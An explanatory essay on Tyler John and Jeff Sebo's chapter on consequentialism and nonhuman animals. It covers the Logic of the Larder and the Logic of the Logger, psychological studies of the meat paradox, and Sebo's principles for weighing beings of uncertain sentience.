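# Tyler John and Jeff Sebo on consequentialism and beings of uncertain moral status

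## The 2020 chapter and the two arguments it answers

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Consequentialists have usually counted animal welfare, meaning how well or badly an animal's life goes for it, among those consequences. Farming, fishing and land clearance change how many animals come to exist and what their lives are like, so a consequentialist needs a view on how many animals there should be. Tyler John and Jeff Sebo addressed that question in *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals* (2020), a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Consequentialism*.

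On the first argument, if farm animals have good lives, it seems that people should eat them so that farmers breed more. On the second, if wild animals have bad lives, it seems that people should destroy their habitat so that fewer are born. Some philosophers treat these conclusions as a reason to give up consequentialism, while others accept them. John and Sebo argue instead that a consequentialist should live mostly by rules that forbid both practices. They hold this view more firmly about farms than about the wild. They don't say how many animals there should be, and they consider the matter too complicated for a conclusive answer.

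John, the first author, worked on the chapter while doing a doctorate at Rutgers University on political philosophy and institutional design. He later led grantmaking on the governance of emerging technologies, especially AI, at Longview Philanthropy. PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, lists a 2021 piece he wrote with William MacAskill on making governments take future generations into account. Sebo is a philosopher at New York University. His curriculum vitae (2026) lists a 2018 book with Christopher Schlottmann on food, animals and the environment, and *Chimpanzee Rights* (2018), which he wrote with John and eleven others. Since the chapter came out, he has published *Saving Animals, Saving Ourselves* (2022), *The Moral Circle* (2025), and papers on the moral claims of insects, microbes and AI systems.

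### The moral theory

John and Sebo adopt classical utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. The total covers every sentient being, meaning every being that can have experiences that feel good or bad, from now until the end of time. The theory is hedonist, meaning that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. It is also totalist, meaning that it adds up welfare across individuals, so a world can be improved by adding happy individuals as well as by making existing ones happier. It is maximizing, so an act is right only if no available alternative would do better. Finally, it evaluates each act directly, whereas rule consequentialism judges acts by the best set of rules.

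John and Sebo also assume actualism, though they discuss it only briefly. Suppose a shopper could buy beef from one well-kept herd and stop there, but would in fact go on to buy any beef at all. An actualist counts the later purchases against the first one, because they are part of what will happen if she makes it. A possibilist considers only whether the first purchase belongs to the best course of action open to her. The assumption matters because John and Sebo's case depends heavily on what people predictably go on to do, and they concede that a possibilist might not accept it.

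They also assume that all animals are equal, meaning that similar interests deserve similar consideration regardless of species, though an elephant may have more at stake than an ant.

Most of the chapter depends on a distinction between a criterion of rightness, the principle that determines which acts are right in theory, and a decision procedure, the rules a person uses to choose acts in practice. John and Sebo take the distinction from Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) and R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981), among other works. In his 2021 essay *Utilitarianism and Nonhuman Animals*, Sebo illustrates it with the pursuit of happiness. Someone who constantly asks what would make her happiest will probably not end up very happy. She does better to choose friends and work that suit her and then become absorbed in them. Her happiness is still the measure of whether she chose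 well, but she no longer tries to maximize it with each decision.

Doing the most good may work the same way, and John and Sebo give three reasons. People lack the time and information to apply a complex principle, complex principles leave more room for bias, and much of what people do comes from habit and surroundings, which explicit moral reasoning barely affects. In a 2019 talk in London, Sebo illustrated the first reason by saying that anyone who worked out the expected good and bad effects of every option before every choice would rarely leave the house.

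John and Sebo keep classical utilitarianism as the criterion of right action but recommend that most people follow a mixed procedure, aiming at the best expected results only in ways that respect rights, sustain relationships of care and build good character. They allow rare exceptions, such as killing one person when nothing else will save a million, and accept that a good procedure will sometimes lead a blameless person to the wrong act. They also warn that a theorist can pick whichever procedure gives the answer she wanted and then invent a utilitarian excuse for it. Their own conclusions suit most animal advocates, so the warning applies to John and Sebo too.

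### The Logic of the Larder

The first of the two arguments goes back at least to the Victorian critic Leslie Stephen. In his August 1893 article *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, he disputed T. H. Huxley's view of nature as a contest that morality has to fight against. Stephen replied that species also depend on one another, and gave farming as one example. The pig, he wrote, has "a stronger interest than any one in the demand for bacon". In exchange for an early death, he argued, it gets a good sty, plenty to eat and a superior race to wait on it. Stephen reprinted the article in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896), where Henry Salt, a campaigner for vegetarianism, noticed it. Salt went on attacking the argument for nearly thirty years. His 1914 collection *The Humanities of Diet* contains a piece titled "Logic of the Larder", which is the name philosophers now use for the argument.

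Salt had two objections. The one he developed most fully, in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923), is that existence cannot be compared with non-existence. An existing pig can be happy or unhappy, but there is nothing to say about a pig that never existed, so nobody can claim to have done the pig a favor by breeding it. A totalist can grant all of this, because she compares a world that contains the pig with a world that does not, and she never has to ask whether the pig is better off than if it had never existed. Salt's other objection is harder to answer. In *Mr Leslie Stephen as Moralist* (1896), he pointed out that a father could defend killing and eating his children on the same grounds, and that the argument would equally excuse slavery. A classical utilitarian cannot answer that children have rights which settle the matter in theory. She has to appeal to how such a practice would affect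 people and their conduct, which is close to what John and Sebo later say about farming.

The modern version comes from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (2002), in *Why Meat is Moral, and Veggies are Immoral*, starts in a grocery store. The animal on the shelf is already dead, so buying it does that animal no harm. The purchase does lead farmers to raise more animals, and they will kill those too, but the alternative for those animals is never to have lived. Money not spent on pork goes on other food, so land that would have held pigs grows asparagus and does not turn back into wilderness. Asparagus has little or no moral worth. If the pigs' lives are worth living, the shopper who buys pork therefore does more good than the one who buys vegetables. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

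1. When people buy more meat, farmers breed more animals.
2. Those animals would not otherwise exist, and nothing of similar moral importance would exist in their place.
3. The animals' lives contain more good than bad.
4. Adding beings with good lives does not make the world worse, other things being equal.
5. An act is permissible if no alternative has better consequences.
6. Therefore, other things being equal, buying the meat is permissible.

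The fourth step of this weak version is an assumption in population ethics, the study of how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of beings exist. Philosophers call it a weak form of the Mere Addition Principle, and many theories can accept it. One is the Asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create miserable beings but not bad to leave happy ones uncreated. Other theories accept the step only under tighter conditions. If we rank worlds by average welfare, adding a cow with a mildly pleasant life can make the world worse by lowering the average. On a "critical level" view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold greater than zero.

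The strong version replaces step 4 with the totalist claim that adding good lives makes the world *better*, and its conclusion is that people are required to buy the meat. Suppose a steak and a plate of asparagus are alike in every other effect, and the steer's life was worth five units of welfare. If new happy lives are neutral, the two meals are equally good and either is permissible. On the totalist view, the steak is better by five units, so a maximizer must choose it. This conclusion depends heavily on other things being equal, because the money might do far more good elsewhere, as Matheny and Chan objected in 2005.

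Step 3 depends on what farm animals' lives are actually like. Hanson judged that most farm animals have lives worth living. His reason was that they prefer living to dying and do not want to commit suicide. This is weak evidence, since an animal can struggle to stay alive even when its life holds far more pain than pleasure. John and Sebo look at chickens, which by their figures make up more than 99 percent of farmed land animals in the United States. About 99.9 percent of chickens raised for meat and 98.2 percent of those kept for eggs live in large industrial operations, and their injuries and confinement leave John and Sebo in no doubt that their lives are bad. When they quote Hanson, they add a condition in brackets that limits his claim to animals with good lives, though his own claim covered ordinary supermarket meat. The narrower argument is easier to defend, but it applies to few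 existing animals, perhaps some grass-fed cattle. In future it could also apply to chickens engineered to feel no pain.

### The Logic of the Logger

John and Sebo coined the name of the second argument; its best-known defender is Brian Tomasik, a writer in the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Tomasik (2016), in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, was answering the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who had called for conservation partly for the animals' sake. Tomasik turned Ng's earlier work against him. In 1995 Ng had argued that in most species mothers produce enormous numbers of young, that most of the young die painfully before maturity, and that suffering in nature therefore exceeds enjoyment. Tomasik doubts that people could do much for animals as small and numerous as insects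 and fish, at least without godlike technology. What people can do is see to it that fewer are born. His argument has this shape:

1. Most wild animals have net negative lives, meaning lives with more bad in them than good.
2. People cannot greatly improve those lives.
3. Destroying habitat reduces the number of wild animals for decades, and so prevents more suffering than the destruction causes.
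4. It is not bad for there to be fewer beings with net negative lives.
5. An act is permissible if no alternative has better consequences.
6. Therefore, other things being equal, destroying habitat is permissible.

In the strong version, step 4 becomes the claim that the existence of beings with net negative lives is bad, so a world with fewer of them is better and the destruction is required. Classical utilitarians accept this claim. Even the weak form has opponents, though, again including people who rank worlds by average welfare. If two animals have welfare of minus one and minus nine, their average is minus five. Removing the less miserable animal lowers the average to minus nine, so these people have to call the change a loss. John and Sebo count this against such theories, and most readers will probably agree.

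A classical utilitarian who accepts the factual claims is committed to the strong versions of both arguments. Someone who believes in the Asymmetry rejects the strong Larder argument, because on that view it isn't wrong not to create a happy cow, but can still fully accept the strong Logger argument. Tomasik himself relies on the Asymmetry. Ng would rather keep the biosphere intact until biotechnology can make animals' lives good. Tomasik replies that speculative future happiness matters less than the suffering that would occur in the meantime.

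The two arguments also conflict over beef. Livestock graze 26 percent of Earth's ice-free land, and Tomasik thinks there is a strong possibility that beef production prevents more suffering among wild animals than it causes. If so, beef from a steer that lived miserably might pass Tomasik's test even though it fails Hanson's.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

This discussion involves three uncertainties that are easy to confuse: whether a being is sentient, whether a sentient being's life is good or bad on balance, and what an intervention would cause.

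Atlantic cod show how much doubt about whether animals are sentient can affect doubt about whether their lives are good overall. The chapter cites the philosopher Oscar Horta's estimate that a cod spawns around two million eggs a year, of which on average one reaches adulthood. If the young fish can suffer, each survivor comes with a vast number of short, painful lives, and the total looks terrible. If they can't, only the survivor's life needs assessing, and it might be good. John and Sebo address this only by saying that the young have such lives "assuming they are sentient", and then go on as if the assumption held.

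John and Sebo focus mostly on the balance of good and bad in animals' lives. The open factual questions they list at the start include whether farmed and wild animals have positive or negative welfare and whether one person's behavior changes how many exist, but not who is sentient. They cite a 2019 paper by Groff and Ng for the claim that wild lives are not clearly net negative. Tomasik had borrowed an earlier argument from the same Ng. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, goes further and denies that anyone can show whether the good or the bad is greater. Tomasik himself hedges his premise with "probably, in my view".

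Doubt about the effects of interventions is a bigger problem for the argument about wild animals than for the one about farmed animals. On farming, John and Sebo set aside whether a single purchase changes the number of animals bred, and say only that they find Shelly Kagan's 2011 defense of individual responsibility persuasive. In the wild, removing one species changes the numbers of those it ate and those that ate it, and ecologists can seldom predict where the changes will stop. Tomasik admits that fishing may increase the sea life one step down the food chain, and that irrigating a desert for cattle destroys a habitat but adds plants for more animals to eat.

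The chapter's own figures suggest that it should have discussed sentience more. John and Sebo put the number of wild vertebrates alive at any time between 10^13 and 10^16, and the number of invertebrates between 10^18 and 10^22. Invertebrates outnumber vertebrates at least a hundredfold, and whether they can suffer is far less certain. Yet John and Sebo write of "possibly septillions of sentient beings" in the wild, a total they could hardly reach without counting insects and similar animals. Elsewhere in the chapter, they mention sentience mostly as something that meat-eaters play down in the animals they eat, and then in a closing remark about artificial minds. Sebo discussed the question separately in his 2021 essay, where he reported an emerging consensus that all vertebrates are sentient but said only that insects might be.

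## Choosing a rule for farmed and wild animals

John and Sebo begin their reply to the Logic of the Larder by observing that people who eat meat tend to play down the minds of the animals they eat. They accept the argument in theory, but note that buying meat also has indirect effects on attitudes, habits and later behavior. They think these effects are bad enough to outweigh the good lives of animals raised for meat in all but the most fanciful cases. They conclude that a person who follows a rule against eating animals will do more good than one who decides case by case.

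### A strict rule or case-by-case choice

The reply begins with the claim that eating animals lowers people's regard for them. The philosopher Cora Diamond observed in 1978 that people refrain from eating their dead because they see a human being as someone they have a relationship with, whom it makes no sense to eat, and not because they recognize a duty. Lori Gruen later argued that people who turn animals into consumable objects stop seeing them as beings they could empathize with. John and Sebo draw on these remarks to predict that someone who regards cows as food will take their suffering less seriously, and that this will affect how she votes, what she donates to and what she says to her friends. Much of the harm could then fall on animals she never eats.

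Exceptions make a rule against eating animals harder to follow. A "conscientious omnivore" eats animal products only when she thinks the animals had good lives. She has to make this judgment at family dinners and in restaurants that probably buy from decent farms, often when something on the menu looks good. She can rarely check the facts, so the rule is easy to bend. John and Sebo expect her to end up eating animals that lived badly as well.

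The good a conscientious omnivore does can depend heavily on how often she lapses and eats factory-farmed meat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she eats 100 meat meals in a year. Ninety come from animals with good lives, and each adds one unit of welfare to the world. The other ten are lapses, and each removes twenty units. Her total is 90 − 200 = −110, which is worse than the zero she would score by eating no meat. If *p* is the share of meals that are lapses, her policy breaks even when 1 − *p* = 20*p*, so *p* = 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. With four lapses in 100 meals, her total is +16, and she does more good than someone who never eats meat.

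John and Sebo don't build a model like this, and the answer depends on the figures. If a lapse did only five units of harm, she could lapse at up to one meal in six without her policy doing net harm. The example also leaves out her attitudes. If each meat meal did one unit of harm by lowering her regard for animals, her policy would do no net good even if she never lapsed. The two parts of the reply therefore support each other, but someone who rejects both estimates can keep eating the occasional grass-fed steak without inconsistency.

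John and Sebo rely on the psychologist Hank Rothgerber's *Can You Have Your Meat and Eat It Too?* (2015) for evidence that conscientious omnivores lapse. Conscientious omnivores in that study reported breaking their diet more often than vegetarians did and feeling less guilty about it. They also felt less disgust at factory-farmed meat. John and Sebo point out that people won't report lapses they have explained away to themselves. The rule may not have caused these differences, since people who choose the looser diet may care less about animals to begin with. *Underlying Differences Between Conscientious Omnivores and Vegetarians*, Faunalytics' summary of a related Rothgerber survey of nearly two hundred people, describes significant differences in how the two groups see themselves in relation to animals.

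Vegetarians also lapse. Rothgerber (2014), in *A comparison of attitudes toward meat and animals*, cites a representative American survey in which people who called themselves vegetarians ate an average of 83.2 grams of meat a day, nearly 40 percent of what omnivores reported. *When vegetarians eat meat* (2022) therefore treats the word "vegetarian" as a marker of social identity more than an exact description of a diet. The fair comparison is between the two rules as people actually follow them. In the invented example, a vegetarian who ate factory-farmed meat on six of the same 100 occasions would score −120, slightly worse than the omnivore. John and Sebo's argument depends on vegetarians breaking their rule substantially less often than omnivores break theirs. The 2015 study suggests that they do, but John and Sebo give no lapse rate for either group.

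### What the experiments measured

Most people like animals and also like eating them, which psychologists call the "meat paradox". One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their own beliefs. Meat-eaters could relieve it by deciding that the animals they eat don't have much of a mind.

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) ran the experiment closest to John and Sebo's claim, reported in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*. They gave people dried beef or dried nuts, then asked them to rate how much a cow deserved moral treatment on a seven-point scale. The beef-eaters' average rating was 5.57 and the nut-eaters' was 6.08. Half a point is a noticeable difference after a few bites, though both groups rated the cow well above the middle of the scale. Eating beef had only an indirect effect on how far people thought the cow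 had the mental states needed to suffer.

People may think less of an animal even if they don't eat it themselves. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, told 80 Americans about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea. One group read only that the population was large and steady. The other groups also read that storms often knock the kangaroos out of trees and kill them, that local people hunt and eat them, or that local people eat the ones killed by storms. Readers who learned that people eat the kangaroo thought it less able to suffer, however it had died. John and Sebo report that moral concern fell as well, but the direct effect on concern was weak, and a difference that size would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Bratanova and her colleagues found the drop in concern only through a statistical model in which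 thinking an animal suffers less leads people to care less about it. None of the participants had been to Papua New Guinea, so the experiment has more to do with living in a society that treats animals as food than with anyone's own diet, and the effect could extend to strict vegetarians, who know that other people eat animals.

The best-known results come from Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2011), in *Don't Mind Meat?*. They asked 71 Australian psychology students to rate 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities and to say how willing they would be to eat each one. They excluded the eight vegetarians from the analysis. The more willing students were to eat an animal, the less mind they thought it had. The correlation was −.42, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none. John and Sebo cite this figure, but it doesn't show whether people deny minds to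 the animals they eat or prefer to eat animals they already think of as mindless.

Two further experiments in the same paper, which John and Sebo don't describe, are better evidence about cause. Bastian and his colleagues showed 66 meat-eating students a cow and a sheep, and said that one would move to another paddock to graze while the other would go to slaughter. On average, the students rated the grazing animal's mental capacities at 4.30 out of 7 and those of the animal going to slaughter at 4.08. In the last experiment, 120 students wrote an essay about how meat reaches the supermarket while looking at the food they expected to taste. Those expecting roast beef or lamb lowered their ratings of an animal's mind from 4.31 to 4.03, while those expecting apples barely changed theirs. Nobody had eaten anything yet, so expecting to eat meat was enough to lower the ratings.

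Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two experiments as a registered report, in which reviewers approve the plan before anyone collects data. With 959 American meat-eaters, they found a correlation of −.45 across animals between edibility and perceived mind, almost the same as in the original. Participants still attributed more mind to a grazing animal than to one due to be killed (4.81 against 4.66), though the difference was smaller, at 0.30 standard deviations compared with 0.40 in the original. An additional analysis, which compared people instead of animals, gives John and Sebo less support. People who saw more mind in animals were only slightly less willing to eat them (*r* = −.06). Jacobs and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Possidónio and colleagues, which used mostly mammals and birds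 and found no link between edibility and perceived mind.

Chambers (2024), in *Confirmatory evidence that the denial of animal minds explains the "meat paradox"*, endorsed the replication by Jacobs and colleagues for a peer-review service. The title slightly overstates the result, because Jacobs and colleagues left out the experiment with the roast meat and the apples, which tested the dissonance explanation most directly. Urban, Beran and colleagues (2022), in *Don't mind meat*, planned another replication of the slaughter experiment to test whether the effect is stronger in people who eat meat. A stronger effect in meat eaters would support John and Sebo's argument, which depends on eating meat making a difference.

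Their remaining evidence fits the argument less well. Kunst and Hohle (2016), in *Meat eaters by dissociation*, ran six experiments on how the presentation of meat affects people. In one, 288 Norwegians felt less sympathy for a slaughtered chicken when they saw it minced than when they saw it whole (2.91 against 3.41 out of 7). In another, 168 Americans felt less empathy for a roast pig without its head and were more willing to eat it. Meat dishes appealed less to people when a restaurant menu listed "cow" and "pig" instead of "beef" and "pork". But Kunst and Hohle measured perceived mind in two of the experiments and found no change in either. Their participants seem to have briefly forgotten about the animal without thinking less of it. And although John and Sebo list the word "harvesting" among the things that reduced empathy, it had no direct effect on empathy in the experiment. These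 experiments show how packaging and language make meat easier to eat, but John and Sebo need evidence about how eating meat affects people afterwards.

Ratings that people give within minutes of a snack can't show how long the change lasts or whether it builds up over years. Bastian and colleagues concede that many meat-eaters feel no dissonance when they eat a steak, perhaps because a lifetime of meals has already settled how they think about cows. If so, one more meal may change little. Long-term comparisons exist, but they don't establish cause. In *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues found that vegetarians and vegans see more mind in most kinds of animal than omnivores do, but that may be why they stopped eating them. There is even less evidence about behavior. The Vegan Society's *Dissociating meat from its animal origins* summarizes a review of 21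 publications on how people separate meat from animals, and the reviewers found no study that had measured people's later behavior. None of the experiments that John and Sebo describe compared meat from well-treated animals with factory-farmed meat, the comparison a conscientious omnivore would want. The experiments therefore make it plausible that eating animals lowers people's regard for them, but they leave the size of the effect almost entirely open, and a utilitarian's choice of rule depends on that size.

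### Farming as an institution

John and Sebo add that a legal meat industry affects everyone's attitudes, including those of people who never buy from it. When the law permits a practice, people infer that most others accept it and tend to adjust their own views to match. The industry also pays for much of the imagery of farm life, which usually hides how the animals live. John and Sebo compare this with Angela Davis's argument that films and television have made prisons so familiar that people can hardly imagine life without them, although few know what happens inside.

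Much more is at stake than one person's lapses, because future generations will decide how to treat farmed animals, wild animals and perhaps digital beings, and there may be vast numbers of each. If farming makes people slower to extend moral concern to other species, the eventual harm could exceed any harm done on today's farms. The argument is also hard to check, since a tiny effect on attitudes multiplied by an enormous future population can outweigh almost any benefit.

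John and Sebo also doubt that a society could stop at humane farming. Producers keep meat cheap by crowding animals, spending little on veterinary care and using breeds that grow so fast that they are chronically ill. Reversing these practices would raise prices sharply, and John and Sebo are "highly skeptical" that such a system could feed anyone beyond the very wealthiest. Small subsistence farms might do better for a while, until market pressure pushes them to industrialize. John and Sebo give no cost estimates. Still, a defender of the Larder needs farms where animals live well and whose meat ordinary people can afford, and she seems to bear the burden of showing that such farms are possible.

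John and Sebo allow exceptions to the rule, chiefly for people who need meat to survive. Other exceptions would require circumstances serious enough to justify suspending human rights as well. They are less sure about eggs, dairy, clothing and research, where they expect weaker effects on attitudes, and they suspect that a plastic containing some animal by-product has no such effect. They also accept that the best rule may vary from person to person. Someone who thinks she lapses unusually rarely might therefore conclude that a different rule suits her. John and Sebo reply that people are poor judges of their own biases and should assume they share the common ones.

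### Other rules from the same theory

Hare, from whom John and Sebo take much of their method, reached a different conclusion about meat. Nicolas Delon's *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism* (2020) describes the case that Hare and his follower Gary Varner made for humane farming. Varner's rule for daily life forbids killing sentient animals unnecessarily, but he doesn't count humane farming as unnecessary killing when it produces the best results overall. He thinks there is a reasonable case for eating small amounts of meat from cattle that graze on open land, and he likes a proposal to ranch bison across the Great Plains. Hare suggested that raising animals might even be a duty on land too poor for crops.

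Delon's objection is psychological. Hare and Varner regard most farm animals as replaceable, meaning that nothing of value is lost if someone painlessly kills a happy pig and breeds another equally happy one. They also want people to respect pigs. Delon doubts that anyone can keep these two attitudes apart, because a farmer who believes that the next pig will make up for this one won't treat this one with much respect for long. He also thinks that replaceability is too controversial for everyday moral rules to presuppose it. This supports John and Sebo, whom he cites among the consequentialists who reject the replaceability argument. But they face the same underlying difficulty, which Delon traces to Bernard Williams. They ask people to treat eating animals as wrong in principle while believing that it is wrong only because of its effects, and people who keep that belief in mind may start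 looking for exceptions.

The disagreement also shows why John and Sebo worry that people will pick whichever rule suits them. Hare can cite the good lives of animals on open pasture, while John and Sebo can cite the lapses of people who seek out meat from such animals. Both arguments are reasonable, and choosing between them on consequentialist grounds would require figures that neither side has. John and Sebo say that they can't fully address the worry and will treat their own analysis with some skepticism. A better safeguard would be to say in advance what evidence would change the rule. For farming, the lapse-rate example suggests reliable records showing that ordinary conscientious omnivores hardly ever eat factory-farmed meat and that their regard for animals doesn't fall.

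PhilArchive lists six works that cite "Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals". None of their abstracts presents the work as a reply to the chapter, but two of the works bear on its assumptions. Jacob Barrett and Sarah Raskoff (2023) criticize the common answers to the objection that one shopper is very unlikely to affect how many animals farmers breed, and they offer a different argument for veganism. Heather Browning and Walter Veit (2023) challenge the evidence that suffering dominates wild animals' lives, which is the central premise of the Logic of the Logger.

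### Applying the rule to the wild

John and Sebo answer the Logger much as they answer the Larder. People who hunt, fish or clear land come to regard animals as expendable, and they become more willing to kill for bad reasons the more often they kill for good ones. A rule against destroying animals and their habitat should therefore do more good than deciding case by case.

John and Sebo cite no experiment on hunting, logging or habitat destruction, and extend the findings about meat by analogy. They guess that those findings occur because most people believe it is wrong to kill and exploit any being that matters morally. When people notice that they and everyone around them do this to animals, they conclude that animals must not matter. If that is right, clearing a forest should have the same effect as eating a steak. But personal appetite also seems to matter, which weakens the analogy.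 In the experiment with roast meat and apples, only the students who expected to eat the meat lowered their view of the animal's mind. Someone who supports clearing a forest to spare insects a painful death has no such appetite, and she acts because she thinks insects matter. The result may be different for a developer who wants the land.

Tomasik had anticipated this kind of reply. He asked whether advocates want to encourage people to hold back from the right act because others may misinterpret it. He also saw value in "promoting a culture of compassionate consequentialism", since a movement that avoids uncomfortable conclusions may ignore huge sources of suffering in future, as he thinks it now ignores suffering in the wild. John and Sebo agree that the problem is urgent, but answer that people can act on it by giving wild animals medical care, reducing the numbers killed by humans and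 domesticated animals, and researching better interventions, all of which also build respect for animals. They think the main danger is that taking part in the destruction would make people see animals as having less sentience and moral standing, whatever their motives, rather than that others would misinterpret it. This claim is central to the disagreement, and John and Sebo support it only with the analogy to meat.

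They then compare three ways in which people might live in the long run, each of which could go well or badly.

| Future | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Living with wild animals | People respect wild animals and help them, but predation and mass early death mostly continue | People slide back into indifference and leave things as they are |
| Domesticating wild animals | Sanctuaries give animals much better lives and follow their preferences where possible, at great cost | People confine far more animals in places like today's zoos |
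| Letting wild animals die out | Careful intervention ends nearly all suffering in the wild | People destroy habitat carelessly, many animals die slowly, and contempt for animals grows |

John and Sebo think the first future is the easiest to achieve, and they worry that even careful extinction would teach people to respond to suffering by removing those who suffer. They sensibly decline to draw a strong conclusion, since they don't estimate how likely each outcome is or how much suffering it involves. If most wild animals have bad lives, living with them leaves far more suffering than either alternative would if it went well. A classical utilitarian could then prefer living with wild animals only because the alternatives are too likely to go wrong or because of the attitudes that living with them would encourage.

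John and Sebo advise people to wait for now before acting on a large scale. Nobody yet knows how to change wild populations without destabilizing the whole biosphere, and few people would support the attempt. A few decades of research and advocacy could improve both our knowledge and public support, and they judge the harm from the delay to be small by comparison. They admit that wild animals will go on suffering in the meantime.

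They hold this view only weakly, because the direct effects could be much larger in the wild than on farms. On farms, the Larder's possible benefit is some additional cattle with pleasant lives, and a modest harm to people's attitudes could outweigh that. In the wild, there are so many animals that preventing their suffering might outweigh even a serious loss of respect for animals. John and Sebo say they would change their minds if they learned that wild animals' lives were bad enough in total, though they doubt they will. They regard the Larder as refuted but say only that the Logger "fails at present".

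## Deciding how much weight to give a being that may not be sentient

John and Sebo mostly assume that the animals they discuss can suffer, so they never explain how much a beetle should count if nobody knows whether beetles feel anything. Sebo had been working on that problem for years before their chapter appeared. In *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (2024), he traces this work to *Reconsider the Lobster*, an essay he put online in 2015. The essay grew into *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, a journal article published in May 2018, which compares three principles for treating a being when we can't tell whether it is sentient. John and Sebo didn't use these principles in the chapter, but one of them fits the utilitarianism they adopted very well.

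### Three principles and one beetle

The incautionary principle permits people to treat a being of uncertain sentience as if it felt nothing. The precautionary principle requires them to treat it as sentient. The expected value principle requires them to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were, which gives the being's expected weight.

Suppose a woman finds a beetle in her pantry. To use invented numbers, there is a 10 percent chance that it is sentient, and if it is, it would lose 20 units of welfare in a slow death from poison. The time and trouble of carrying it outside would reduce her own welfare by 5 units. On the incautionary principle, she may count the beetle's loss as zero and use the poison. On the precautionary principle, she must count all 20 units, so she has to carry it outside. On the expected value principle, the beetle's loss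 counts as 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, and a utilitarian would tell her to use the poison. The utilitarian would tell her to carry the beetle outside if doing so reduced her welfare by only one unit, or if the reduction were still 5 units but the chance of sentience were above 25 percent.

The incautionary principle is easy to follow, and it never requires sacrifices for a being that may feel nothing. But it lets people treat a being as non-sentient whether the chance of sentience is 1 percent or 90 percent. Nobody can directly observe any mind except their own, so if the slightest doubt counted as uncertainty, people could also ignore each other's pain. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) imagines someone who is 90 percent confident in a moral theory that permits a killing and 10 percent confident in one that forbids it. It seems wrong for her to kill as if the first theory were certain. Sebo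 thinks the same applies to someone who is 90 percent confident in a theory of mind that implies plants feel nothing.

Sebo defends precaution by arguing that treating someone as an object is worse than treating something as a subject. He also thinks that people in the past more often excluded beings who mattered than included beings who didn't. But the precautionary principle gives a worm with a tiny chance of sentience the same benefit of the doubt as a dog, however large the sacrifice.

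Suppose a seafood company could spend 10 units on a gentler way of killing mussels. There is a 1 percent chance that the mussels are sentient, and if they are, the present method harms them by 500 units. Under the precautionary principle, the company should pay. But the expected harm is only 0.01 × 500 = 5 units, so spending 10 to prevent it makes things worse by 5 on average. Over a hundred unrelated cases like this, the company would spend 1,000 units to prevent an expected harm of 500.

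*Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, an essay on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, makes the same objection using the example of paper mills that could replace chlorine with a new bleaching agent. The new agent's by-products might be terrible but probably won't be. If switching costs nothing, the mills should switch without waiting years for chemists to finish their tests, but a simple precautionary principle would make them wait.

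A classical utilitarian who is unsure of the facts therefore has good reason to go by expected value. She might still teach other people to be cautious, because the experiments on meat suggest that people underestimate the minds of animals they use for food. If the seafood company's 1 percent should be 3 percent, the expected loss is 15 units and the gentler method is worth using. Caution could then be a sensible decision procedure, even though it would waste resources if everyone's estimates were accurate.

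Expected value also has problems. It requires a probability of sentience and a quantity of welfare, and nobody can measure either for a beetle. If the beetle is sentient, it loses all 20 units, and the woman who counted 2 has underestimated the harm. A defender can reply that every decision under risk can go wrong this way, and that we should judge her by what she could have known. If a population is large enough, even a tiny probability of sentience can also decide what we should do, an implication Sebo calls Pascal's bugging.

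In 2018 Sebo concluded that the precautionary and expected value principles are both more plausible than the incautionary one. If we accept either, he argued, we ought to treat many beings as having at least partial moral status. We would then have to accept that morality is more demanding than we thought, and that we know less about what it requires. He still didn't choose between the two principles in *Moral Circle Explosion*, which he drafted in 2022 and published in *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics* in 2026.

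### Estimating the probability and the weight

The evidence on insect sentience is mixed. Sebo mentions that some mantids keep mating while being eaten alive, which suggests that they feel little. But flies seem to benefit from human antidepressants, and an insect can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. He thinks octopuses are probably sentient, is very unsure about insects, and gives nematodes, microscopic worms with a few hundred neurons each, a low but nonzero chance. Theories of consciousness differ even more widely. Higher-order theories, which require a conscious being to represent its own mental states, may exclude most of these animals, while panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature, includes them all.

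The weight has to be an estimate of what the beetle would lose *if* it were sentient. Someone who doubts that beetles feel anything might mistakenly count that doubt twice, first by lowering the loss from 20 units to 2 and then by multiplying by 10 percent. Her answer would be 0.2 units when it should be 2.

Once we assume sentience, we have to decide whether the same amount of suffering matters equally in every animal. Under Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration, it does, though we might still save an elephant before a mouse because the elephant can suffer more. Shelly Kagan argues that the same amount of suffering matters more in an animal with higher moral status, which depends on how much sentience or agency the animal has. Sebo calls this "a kind of double counting", because the elephant's greater capacities count once in how much it suffers and again in how much its suffering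 matters.

Singer's and Kagan's views can lead to opposite choices. Suppose we can save either an elephant that would suffer 10 units or six mice that would each suffer 2. Singer would save the mice, because their 12 units outweigh the elephant's 10. If we follow Kagan and multiply the elephant's suffering by 0.8 and the mice's by 0.2, the totals become 8 and 2.4, and we should save the elephant. John and Sebo assume that all animals are equal, which puts them on Singer's side. On their view, a beetle's moral weight depends entirely on how much welfare it has at stake.

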